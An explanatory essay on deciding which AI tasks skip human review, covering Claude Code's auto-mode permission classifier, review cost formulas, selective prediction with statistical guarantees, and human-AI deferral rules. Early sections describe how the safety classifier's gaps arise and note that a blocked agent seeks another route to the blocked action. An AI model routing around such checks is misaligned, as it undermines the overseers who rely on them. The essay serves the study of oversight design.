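# Who decides which tasks are safe to hand to an AI without review

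## What the routing decision is and what it costs to get wrong

Organisations that use AI systems rarely have people check everything those systems do. A hospital may let an algorithm clear some scans and send the others to a doctor. A software firm may let a coding agent edit files on its own but require a person's approval before the agent deletes anything. In each case, a *router* decides whether a task goes to the AI alone or to human review. The router can be a rule, a model or a person. *Review* means that a person checks the task or its result before it takes effect, so reading a log the next morning does not count.

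Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shows how early much of this sorting happens. It lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands on a developer's computer. Suppose a developer asks it to tidy up a project. The agent searches the code, rewrites a source file, runs the test suite (which the developer has put on a list of permitted commands) and then tries to delete a batch of old branches (parallel lines of work) from the shared server. In "auto mode", the default in current versions, only the deletion is checked. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, the user's own rules first settle any actions they match. Of the rest, read-only actions and most edits inside the working directory go ahead, and nearly everything else goes to a second model, the classifier.

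Nobody looked at the search, the edit or the test run. Anthropic had already decided about the first two when it wrote the order, and the developer had decided about the third when adding the test command to the list. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* justifies the decision about edits by noting that developers can inspect them later through version control. That is a sensible judgment about edits in general, but it was made without seeing any particular edit. It also applies to many actions. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier stress test of one product's auto mode in which many of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier.

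The branch deletion comes from Anthropic's internal incident log. The classifier would block it because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The agent would then receive the reason for the block and look for another way, without a person stepping in. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. *Coverage*, the share of tasks the AI handles without review, is at or near 100% in a session that reaches neither limit.

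Three more terms are needed to say whether that is too high. The *stakes* of a task are the harm that would follow if the AI did it wrongly, whatever the chance of that. A router's *miss rate* is the share of tasks needing review or blocking that it lets through. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe tasks that it blocks or sends to review. The two rates have different denominators:

- miss rate = risky tasks let through ÷ all risky tasks
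- false-alarm rate = safe tasks stopped ÷ all safe tasks

Anthropic's classifier has two stages: a quick filter and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of a small set of real overreaching actions and raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary traffic. With the second stage added, misses rose to 17% and false alarms fell to 0.4%. If ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the filter alone would let through fewer than one of them on average and stop about 850 safe actions. Both stages together would let through about two dangerous actions and stop about 40 safe ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a miss does compared with an interruption.

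The rates also depend on what the evaluators count as risky. Yang and colleagues label an action risky if its target is outside the set the user's task permits, while Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or that someone flagged afterwards. The miss rates from the two evaluations are therefore not directly comparable.

### Four deciders, and whoever sets their threshold

The simplest router is a fixed rule written in advance, such as Claude Code's list of safe tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a broader version, in which automated policy handles low-risk, reversible actions while people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. Such a rule is predictable and takes few resources to apply, but it treats every task in a category alike.

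Alternatively, the AI doing the task can decide when to bring in a person. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes an early case, a Microsoft program called LookOut. It read the user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or went ahead. Current agents routinely make this kind of decision. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls* reports that, in a study Anthropic released in February 2026, Claude paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and asked roughly twice as many on highly complex tasks as on simple ones. The weakness of this approach is that an agent has no reason to ask when it doesn't notice its own mistake, such as taking a shared server for a test server.

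A second model avoids some of that because it can evaluate the action without the first model's explanation. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that they cannot lead it to wrongly approve an action.

The remaining decider is a person who chooses case by case, such as a developer who picks a mode at the start of a session or a manager who hands one job to the AI and keeps the next. Unlike a reviewer, this person chooses which work anyone will look at. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

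Someone else sets the threshold that each decider applies. *Jev-Guard* (2026), a second-model router, returns "ask" when its model's score for "allow" falls below 0.55, a cutoff its designers fixed. Anthropic instructs the first stage of its classifier to err toward blocking. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which raises the agent's own threshold for asking. The author of a fixed rule draws the line between its categories. Even a developer choosing a mode starts from the vendor's default, which an employer's administrator can override, and in some fields the law constrains all of them.

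### When review pays

Where should the threshold sit? Take a single task. The AI gets it wrong with probability p, and an error costs c. If nobody reviews the task, the expected loss is p × c. Review costs r, mostly in the reviewer's time, and catches a share q of errors, so with review the expected loss is r + (1 − q) × p × c. Subtract one from the other and review pays when

**q × p × c > r**

Suppose the AI errs on 2% of tasks, a reviewer catches half of its errors, and each review costs $5. Review then prevents an error on 1% of tasks, so it breaks even when an error costs $5 ÷ 0.01 = $500. If an error would cost $300, review saves $3 on average, which is less than the $5 it costs, so the AI should do the task alone. If an error would cost $2,000, review saves $20 on average, so a person should review the work.

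The break-even cost depends heavily on q, the share of errors that reviewers catch, which people tend to assume is high. In an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. If reviewers caught errors at that rate, the break-even cost would rise to about $1,840.

The formula also gives the cost of the router's mistakes. An unneeded review wastes at most $5. Skipping review of a task where an error would cost $50,000 saves $5 but gives up an expected saving of $500, a net loss of $495, or about as much as 99 wasted reviews. People notice wasted reviews because they have to sit through them. They notice a skipped review only in the one case in fifty where the AI errs, and then the loss is large. A team that tunes its router in response to complaints will therefore drift toward too little review.

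With q set to 1, the rule above matches one that the quality-control statistician W. E. Deming gave factories in 1986. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), Deming set the tipping point between inspecting nothing and inspecting every part at the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. If all tasks had the same p, q, c and r, the right policy would likewise be to review all of them or none. Routing is therefore useful only to the extent that tasks differ in these values and the router can detect the differences.

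Horvitz's rule for LookOut has the same structure, but the uncertainty is about what the user wants. Let B be the benefit of a wanted action and H the harm of an unwanted one. The program should act when the probability that the user wants the action exceeds H ÷ (H + B). If an unwanted action does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, that probability must exceed 75%.

The simple formula leaves out the fact that reviewers sometimes give wrong answers. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) works through a case that includes them. After a failure, a robot can carry out the repair that fits its diagnosis or first ask a person, who answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. When the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, acting has an expected cost of 7.0 units and asking 5.4, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy, the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so it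 should act. The threshold is 59% accuracy, but it depends on the cost of asking, which is 3 units in this example. If asking costs 1 unit, the robot should ask whenever its accuracy is below 82%. At 6 units the threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

### What each kind of router leaves out

A router that followed the rule exactly would estimate all four quantities for every task. Existing designs estimate one or two of them and use the threshold as a substitute for the others.

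| Router | Chance of error (p) | Share caught by review (q) | Cost of an error (c) | Cost of review (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or risk tier | One guess per category | Left out | One guess per category | Left out |
| Confidence threshold | Estimated per task | Left out | Left out | Buried in the threshold |
| Deferral rule (passes a task to a human expected to do better) | Estimated per task | Approximated by the human's expected accuracy | Left out in the basic form | Sometimes a fixed budget |
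| Permission checker (second model) | Judged indirectly, from whether the user authorised the action | Left out | Judged roughly per action | Buried in the threshold |
| Person choosing case by case | Impression | Usually assumed high | Impression | Felt directly |

The confidence threshold has the most obvious gap, because it ignores how much an error would cost. Suppose the AI has a 2% chance of error on each of two tasks, and an error would cost $50 on the first and $50,000 on the second. A confidence router treats them the same, although if review prevents half of the errors (q = 0.5), it is worth 50 cents on the first task and $500 on the second. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states formally that, for assistants that decide when to offer help, a gate that uses only a probability and a fixed threshold is not guaranteed to be optimal unless the action's other attributes are constant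 or the designer has properly accounted for them.

Permission checkers come closer to assessing how much harm a mistake could do, but the text of a command may not show this. For example, a command that sends code to the team's own repository, which is routine, can look the same as one that leaks the code to a public repository. Anthropic's classifier couldn't distinguish the two until Anthropic gave it information about the destination.

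The burden of review gets less attention than it should. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either keep searching for a missing piece of information or pay a fee to ask a person. The agent should ask at once if the fee is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. In practice the fee is rarely constant, because reviewers are scarce. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not grow just because a fleet of agents can produce more patches. Once the queue is full, each extra review displaces another task, and whatever the reviewer would have caught there is missed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends capping each reviewer's load and, when work exceeds the cap, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. Leaving the cap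 alone and letting each review get shorter would keep r steady on paper while q falls.

### Why a better AI does not settle the matter

Handing more work to an AI that makes fewer mistakes than people can still increase losses if more of its mistakes fall on costly tasks. In an invented example, an error costs $10,000 on 100 of 1,000 tasks and $50 on the other 900. The AI errs on 20 tasks, ten of them costly. People err on 40, spread evenly across all the tasks, so only four of their errors are costly. The AI's errors cost $100,500 in total, compared with $41,800 for people's.

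Adding a router can lower the loss or raise it. If the router gives the costly tasks to people and the cheap ones to the AI, the loss falls to $40,500. If it does the reverse, perhaps because the AI is most confident on the costly tasks, the loss is $101,800, which is worse than using only the AI or only people. Averages do hide such differences between tasks in practice. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) found that doctors were less likely to err on about 5% of retinal photographs than an algorithm that beat them overall.

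Comparing averages also ignores that the alternative to an unreviewed AI is often the same AI with a person checking it. Someone who would do the task worse than the AI may still catch some of its errors. If an AI errs 2% of the time and a reviewer catches half of those errors and adds none, the error rate falls to 1%, even if the reviewer working alone would have erred 4% of the time. A manager can therefore learn little about q from knowing whether the AI beats the person.

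A router's value also depends on what it replaces. Anthropic argues that its classifier, even with a 17% miss rate, is a substantial improvement for developers who had switched off all permission prompts, but arguably a step back for those who read every prompt carefully. In Anthropic's later experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands, far more than the paid testers did. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

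## Sorting by the AI's confidence

Whether a task is worth reviewing depends on how likely the AI is to get it wrong. The usual way to estimate this is to give each answer a confidence score. In *selective prediction*, the AI answers alone when the score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. In a router, abstaining means sending the task to a person.

A firm might use a language model to sort invoices by tax category. After the model picks a category for an invoice, a scoring function turns some property of that answer, such as the probability the model gave it, into a number. The router compares the number with a threshold, say 0.9. An invoice that scores 0.94 goes straight into the accounts and one that scores 0.71 goes to a clerk, regardless of the amount on either invoice.

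### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition, worked out the best threshold for a system that may decline to answer. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention *a*, a fraction between them. The system gives each possible answer, or class, a probability. If the most probable class has probability *m*, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *m*, while abstaining costs *a*. The system should therefore abstain when

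*m* < 1 − *a*

If abstaining is a fifth as bad as making an error, the confidence threshold for answering is 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on whether confidence is above the threshold, so 88% and 96% both lead to an answer.

This restates the earlier rule that review is worthwhile when the AI's chance of error exceeds r ÷ (q × c). That ratio is Chow's *a*. If a $5 review catches half of all errors, the router should require 80% confidence where an error costs $50 and 98% where it costs $500. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) accordingly writes the rule with an abstention cost that can vary by input.

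The rule also needs accurate probabilities. A score is *calibrated* if it matches actual frequencies, so that nine in ten answers scored at 90% are right. If a model is right only 90% of the time when its score is 98%, a 98% threshold lets through five times as many errors at that score as intended. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates are far off.

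Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, let the user set a maximum error rate instead of stating costs. Their method doesn't need probabilities either, only a score that ranks the answers well. They argue that costs are often hard to state, for example when a self-driving system hands control back to the driver.

### Reading a risk-coverage curve

Geifman and El-Yaniv describe a selective system as a pair: a predictor, and a selection function *g* that equals 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. Two numbers then measure its performance:

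- coverage = average of *g* = tasks answered ÷ all tasks
- selective risk = average of (loss × *g*) ÷ coverage = total loss on the answered tasks ÷ tasks answered

If every error counts as 1, selective risk is the error rate among the answers that nobody reviews.

Suppose an AI answers ten questions, and someone ranks the answers from most to least confident. The third, eighth and tenth are wrong. If the AI keeps all ten answers, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 30%. Dropping the least confident answer lowers coverage to 90% and leaves two wrong answers out of nine, a risk of 22%. At 70% coverage, the risk is one in seven, or 14%. At 30% coverage, the risk rises to one in three, or 33%, and at 20% coverage it falls to zero.

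A *risk-coverage curve* plots these pairs, with coverage on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical. Its right-hand end is the AI's ordinary error rate, and raising the threshold moves the router to the left. With a good score, risk falls as coverage falls. With a random score, the curve is flat on average, because abstaining at random discards right and wrong answers in proportion. A bump at the left-hand end, like the one at 30% in the example, means that the AI is wrong on something it is very confident about. The operating point to choose is the rightmost point on the curve where risk is at or below the tolerable error rate. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC, lower is better), but this includes levels of coverage at which nobody would run the system.

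Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories. It got about 6.5% of the images wrong when it answered for all of them.

| Target error rate | Coverage on new images | Error rate on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

Leaving out the 4% of images the AI was least confident about cut the error rate by about a quarter. Reducing the error rate from 1.5% to 0.9% required leaving out another 6% of all images.

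Two systems are comparable only at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions they answer. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes fewer errors and the second gives more correct answers, but this doesn't show which is better at abstaining. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

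### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The invoice firm can look for a threshold using a *calibration set*, a sample of past invoices that a clerk has already categorized correctly. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.9 the model answers 800 of them and gets 8 wrong. The estimated selective risk is 1%, but another 800 invoices could easily have produced 5 errors or 13, so the firm needs a figure that the true risk is unlikely to exceed.

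The Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934, provides one. It is the error rate *b* at which a sample of 800 would contain 8 or fewer errors only 5% of the time. In symbols, with C(800, j) for the number of ways to pick j invoices out of 800, *b* solves

Σ (j = 0 to 8) C(800, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(800 − j) = 0.05

The solution, an upper bound on the true rate, is about 1.8%. A firm can use this threshold to stay below 2% but not to stay below 1%, even though its own estimate is exactly 1%. The 95% means that the procedure, repeated over many calibration sets, gives a bound below the true rate at most one time in twenty.

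Simpler formulas give different answers. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded loss, gives 5.3%. The normal approximation gives 1.6%, which is too low. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking models' reasoning, notes that a threshold chosen with the normal approximation has a guarantee only in the limit as the sample grows, not for a finite sample.

An error rate estimated from few accepted answers is imprecise. One error in 100 gives an estimate of 1%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 4.7%. For this reason, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) warns that estimates of selective risk become unstable at very low coverage, which is where a cautious router operates. Even with no errors, certifying a rate below 1% takes about 300 accepted answers, and certifying one below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

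So far the firm has tested one threshold. If it tests 100 and keeps the one with the highest coverage, an unsafe threshold is more likely to pass by chance. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. The bound for 8 errors in 800 then rises to about 2.8%, so a threshold that passed at 2% now fails. Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of tests by sorting the examples by confidence, testing the middle one, and moving up or down by halves according to the result. With 5,000 examples this takes 13 tests. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, their method reached almost 60% coverage while guaranteeing, with 99.9% probability, that the right label would be missing from the network's five best guesses at most 2% of the time. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) also describes how to avoid the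 correction by picking the threshold on one labelled set and certifying only that threshold on another.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies confidence bounds of this kind to seven language models. Its rule picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the upper bound below the target error rate. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 got 21% of questions wrong. With a 5% target, the Clopper–Pearson rule accepted 57% of the model's answers, of which 4.3% were wrong. With a 10% target, it accepted 77%, of which 9.2% were wrong. The Hoeffding version found no usable threshold for the 5% target in 89 of 100 random splits of the data.

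Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, got 35% of the questions wrong, and the Clopper–Pearson rule found no threshold for the 5% target in 86 of 100 splits. In the other 14, the average error rate on new questions was 5.5%, above the target. This would be expected if only splits with unusually few calibration errors pass. The theorem allows for it because "no threshold found" counts as a success. A team that keeps drawing new calibration sets until one passes is therefore likely to exceed its target. Dong and Shinnou also left out of their experiments the correction for multiple thresholds that their main theorem requires, arguing that risk changes almost steadily with the threshold.

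*Conformal risk control* offers a different kind of guarantee. The version in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) keeps the expected loss on the next task at or below a target. For losses between 0 and 1 and *n* calibration tasks, it takes the lowest threshold at which

(total loss on the calibration tasks + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ target

The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next task. With 999 calibration tasks and a 1% target, the router may make at most nine errors.

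The proof requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any task. That holds if the loss is 1 for an answer that is both unreviewed and wrong, and 0 otherwise. With this loss, however, the target limits unreviewed errors as a share of all tasks. If a router lets through only 100 of the 999 tasks and nine of those answers are wrong, it meets the target even though its selective risk is 9%. The original theorem does not cover selective risk, because selective risk can rise as the threshold rises, as in the ten-question example.

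*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to selective risk. The extension measures how much the risk changes after removing one calibration example and choosing the threshold again, then tightens the target by that amount. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% accuracy target, the estimated adjustment was only 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was just under 90% without the adjustment and just over 90% with it. A method with a high-probability guarantee was more cautious, and its results varied more.

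Conformal risk control keeps the average within the target across all possible calibration sets, so some of those sets yield a threshold that is too low. A high-probability guarantee limits how often that happens. It is more useful to a firm that calibrates once and then runs the router for a year, because that firm has only one calibration set.

### Where the confidence score comes from

All these procedures accept any score, and a poor one reduces coverage but doesn't break the guarantee. For language models, these scores come from five main sources.

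| Signal | How the router obtains it | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Take the probabilities the model gave to the words or word fragments (tokens) of its answer | Almost none |
| Agreement between samples | Generate several answers and measure how far they agree | Several more answers per task |
| Self-verification | Ask the same model whether its answer is correct and take the probability of "True" | One short extra pass |
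| Stated confidence | Ask the model to put its confidence into words or a number | A few more words |
| Internal activations | Train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict correctness from the numbers inside the model | Labelled answers to train on, then very little |

Agreement among sampled answers is often much better than token probability at identifying wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on three models and three sets of factual questions. Of the answers withheld based on average token probability, 59% were wrong. With semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they scatter, 85% of the withheld answers were wrong.

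Probes do well too, and they can work before the answer is complete. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate, at each point in a model's reasoning, the chance that its final answer would be right. The model stops when that chance falls below the value of handing the problem over, which is Chow's rule applied word by word. On difficult olympiad problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When it gave up on 90% of attempts, it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for other methods of choosing when to stop.

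A router can decide before the AI starts, which avoids useless attempts, but models are bad at judging what they can solve without training for it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), models tended to attempt problems that they could not solve. On mathematics problems, one Qwen3 model scored 0.51 for its choices between solving and delegating, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.80, slightly better than using agreement between five sampled answers (0.78) or the lowest token probability in one answer (0.76). Simple fine-tuning on the correct choices left six models with, on average, only a third of their original ability in mathematics.

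Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect because it requires no access to the model's probabilities. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, reviews earlier studies in which the reliability of stated confidence depended heavily on the wording of the request.

Phalod's own experiments concern self-verification. Five small models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which tests difficult reasoning about science, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Each model then judged its own answer. The comparison was with two scores that need no second pass: the average log-probability of the tokens in the chosen option, and their sum. The ranking measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The model with the best results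 was Qwen-7B:

| Test and signal | AUROC | Error rate at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, average token score | 0.555 | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge, self-verification | 0.886 | 12.1% | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, summed token score | 0.753 | 14.8% | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA, average token score | 0.593 | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| TruthfulQA, self-verification | 0.667 | 35.1% | 0.3% |
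| TruthfulQA, summed token score | 0.742 | 25.7% | 11.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification turned a nearly useless router into one that could handle almost half of the questions at a 10% error rate. On TruthfulQA, the router could handle almost none, and the summed score, which takes no extra computation, did better. Some models did worse than guessing. TinyLlama's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The AUROC of a DeepSeek model about as large as Qwen-7B fell from 0.614 to 0.494. Rewording the verification question lowered a smaller Qwen model's AUROC from 0.620 to 0.548.

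Phalod suggests that a model may detect a weak chain of reasoning but not a fluent falsehood it has learned. It cautions that the two tests differ in too many ways to prove this. The summed score is also used to pick the answer, so some of its advantage may come from better answers rather than better confidence estimates.

All of these language-model experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, which are well behind the best current models, so they are better evidence of how the signals compare than of how often a leading model would make mistakes. The safest lesson for a router's designer is to test the signal against the free token scores on the router's own tasks before paying for a second pass.

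### Training the model to abstain

A developer can instead train the model to say "I don't know". TruthRL, one such method, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Models trained this way make fewer errors, but Zhang and colleagues asked whether this is because they abstain better or answer better.

They compared methods at equal coverage and split the selective risk into parts. If *r₀* is the error rate with no abstention and *k* is coverage, then

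selective risk = *r₀* ÷ *k* − answering gain − ((1 − *k*) ÷ *k*) × withheld share wrong

The answering gain is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and withholds 30 answers. If 80% of the withheld answers were wrong, six errors remain among the 70 it gives, a selective risk of 8.6%. If training also corrected a net three answers, three errors remain and the selective risk is 4.3%.

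Measured this way, TruthRL was no better than a threshold on semantic entropy at choosing which answers to withhold. On average, 84% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 85% for the threshold. TruthRL had lower risk because its answers were better, with an average answering gain of about five percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and then applied a threshold to a probe's score. At equal coverage, this combination had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and won 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came entirely from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL's error rate was 0.3 points lower on average. The combination beat two other methods of training abstention, R-Tuning and UCPO, by 8.1 and 9.4 points, but an ordinary threshold on the untrained model also had lower average risk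 than those two.

For a router, control over coverage probably matters more than a point or two of accuracy. Moving a threshold changes coverage without retraining. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings, and a lower reward did not always make the model answer more. At the coverage tested, around a quarter of these systems' answers were wrong, so none of them would be fit to work on such questions without review.

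### When the tasks change

Every guarantee above assumes that future tasks come from the same population as the calibration set. The technical condition is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old and new tasks together would make no difference to the statistics. A new supplier, a change in tax law, a different kind of customer or a software update can break this condition. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge* states that its guarantee covers the complete frozen pipeline, from generating an answer to selecting it, so a firm that switches to a better model has to calibrate again.

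Drift can also make the confidence score itself unreliable. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, shows that raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy only if no band of confidence is more accurate than all the answers above it combined. In film-rating data, a score based on the number of past observations did not meet this condition when tested on later ratings. Accuracy fell at three steps as the threshold rose, the same number as when the system abstained at random. Even a large number of older observations can mislead if, for example, people's tastes have changed. Scores based on recent activity or on disagreement between several models reduced the number of drops to one or two. Doku recommends checking held-out data for such bands before using a threshold.

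Once a router is in use, its calibration data also becomes outdated. Clerks correct the invoices it sends them, so almost all new labels come from answers below the confidence threshold. The firm learns little about the answers above the threshold unless someone also checks a sample of them.

### Averages that hide bad groups

Suppose that 40 of the 800 invoices the model accepted were in a foreign currency, and that six of the eight errors were among them. The overall error rate is still 1%, but it is 15% for foreign invoices and 0.3% for the rest. If foreign invoices grow from 5% to 30% of what the router accepts, the overall rate rises to about 4.7% even if the model doesn't change.

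In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) used a Clopper–Pearson bound to set a single threshold for all questions, then changed the mix of groups. The router exceeded its error budget in up to 47% of trials.

Their remedy is to calibrate a threshold for each group in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then each subject, then each level of difficulty within a subject. They divide the permitted chance of failure among the groups so that the guarantee can hold for all of them at once. The router first checks a new question's score against the most specific group that has a certified threshold. If the score fails there, the router tries the next broader group, and it abstains if the score fails in every group.

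On ARC-Challenge, two of the three models stayed within budget in all 500 trials, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. Doing so reduced their coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro test, one of the two abstained on every question, and the other still slightly exceeded the budget in some groups. The default version of the method reuses the same calibration data at several levels, which weakens the formal guarantee by less than 1% on average, but by as much as 34% in the worst case on the small ARC set.

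Small groups are the hardest to protect. Salem and colleagues leave out any group with fewer than 30 calibration examples. With exactly 30 and no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 9.5%, so a single error would push it past a 10% limit. Someone also has to identify the groups in advance. If the firm never records the currency of an invoice, it can't calibrate a separate threshold for foreign ones.

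### Confident answers with high stakes

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how much an error would cost, and neither does a guarantee on selective risk if it counts all errors equally. The bound for eight wrong invoices is 1.8% whether each one costs the firm $50 or $50,000.

Chow's rule takes the cost of an error into account. If a review costs $5 and catches half of all errors, and an error would cost $50,000, the AI should file an invoice without review only if it is at least 99.98% certain that the invoice is correct. Few confidence scores are reliable to that many decimal places, and no ordinary calibration set could confirm that a score is that reliable.

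The mathematics also works if a firm counts losses in dollars. The conformal formula then adds the largest possible loss where it previously added 1. If that loss is $50,000 and the firm will accept an average loss of $5 per task, it needs at least 9,999 calibration tasks before any threshold that lets work skip review can meet that limit, even if the AI makes no errors on them. The firm also needs to know what an error on each of those tasks would have cost, and the confidence score doesn't include that information.

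## Deferral rules that compare the AI with the human

A confidence threshold takes no account of the person who receives the tasks below it. Suppose a firm sets the threshold at 80% and two kinds of task arrive. On the first kind, the AI is right 90% of the time and the firm's clerk 95%. The AI clears the threshold and answers alone, although the clerk would make half as many errors. On the second kind, the AI is right 70% of the time and the clerk 60%. The router sends these tasks to the clerk, who does worse. With 100 tasks of each kind, the expected errors are:

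| Policy | First kind | Second kind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% confidence threshold | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Clerk does everything | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| AI does everything | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Whoever is better at each kind | 5 | 30 | 35 |

The threshold does worse than having no router at all.

With *deferral*, a human who is expected to do better takes over the task instead of checking the AI's answer, so the earlier rule for when review pays needs a small change. If the AI errs with probability p and the human with probability h, an error costs c and the human's time costs r, deferral pays when

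**(p − h) × c > r**

On the first kind of task, the AI's chance of error, p, is 5 percentage points higher than the clerk's, h. If the clerk's time costs $5 per task, deferring to the clerk saves money when an error costs more than $100. On the second kind, p is lower than h, so deferring never saves money, however unsure the AI is and however costly the error.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that screens for melanoma and may be very inaccurate on the rare type without pigment. A rule based on the model's confidence would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

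### Dividing eye photographs between doctors and an algorithm

Raghu and colleagues turned this comparison into an optimization problem. A planner has a set of cases and a limited budget B of human effort, such as the number of times a doctor can read an image. The planner chooses a set S of cases for the algorithm alone, leaves the rest, T, to people, and decides how much effort k to spend on each case in T. The aim is to minimise

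Σ (cases in S) algorithm's error + Σ (cases in T) human error after effort k

while the total effort stays within B. Automating everything and automating nothing are both special cases of this problem.

Solving it exactly would require knowing how human error falls with effort on every case. Raghu and colleagues simplified it by giving every case in T the same effort. If there are enough doctors to read each image once and the algorithm takes half of the images, each remaining image can have two readings. Every image then gets a *triage score*:

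triage score = expected human error with that many readings − expected algorithm error

The algorithm reads the images with the highest scores, where the score is the doctors' probability of error minus the algorithm's. If two doctors would err on an image with probability 5% and the algorithm with probability 1%, the score is +4 points and the image is a good candidate for automation. If the probabilities are 2% and 6%, the score is −4 points and doctors should read it. The planner repeats this for different shares of automated images and keeps the best one.

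Raghu and colleagues tested this kind of rule on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to find eye damage from diabetes. They trained one small network to predict whether doctors would disagree about an image and another to predict whether the algorithm's grade would differ from the doctors'. In the final test, they checked every decision against a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion. Doctors working alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, the algorithm about 4%, and the best division of images between them about 3.5%. Per 10,000 images, full automation would make about 150 fewer errors than doctors alone, and dividing the images would prevent about 50 more.

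Part of that gain comes from uneven performance. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images and far more errors than its average on a small set, which doctors could take over. The rest comes from using the time doctors save for second and third readings, which matter because a single doctor seldom did better than the algorithm. A hospital that automated half of its images and halved its reading staff would lose these extra readings.

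Triage by the algorithm's own uncertainty also beat both full automation and doctors alone, though by less than triage by the two trained predictors. The AI's confidence can therefore be useful for triage when the human is fairly reliable on the cases the AI finds hard. Ranking cases by the true difference between AI and human error rates, which would not be available in practice, did much better than using either the uncertainty score or the trained predictors. Raghu and colleagues conclude that better triage predictors may improve results more than further small gains in diagnosis.

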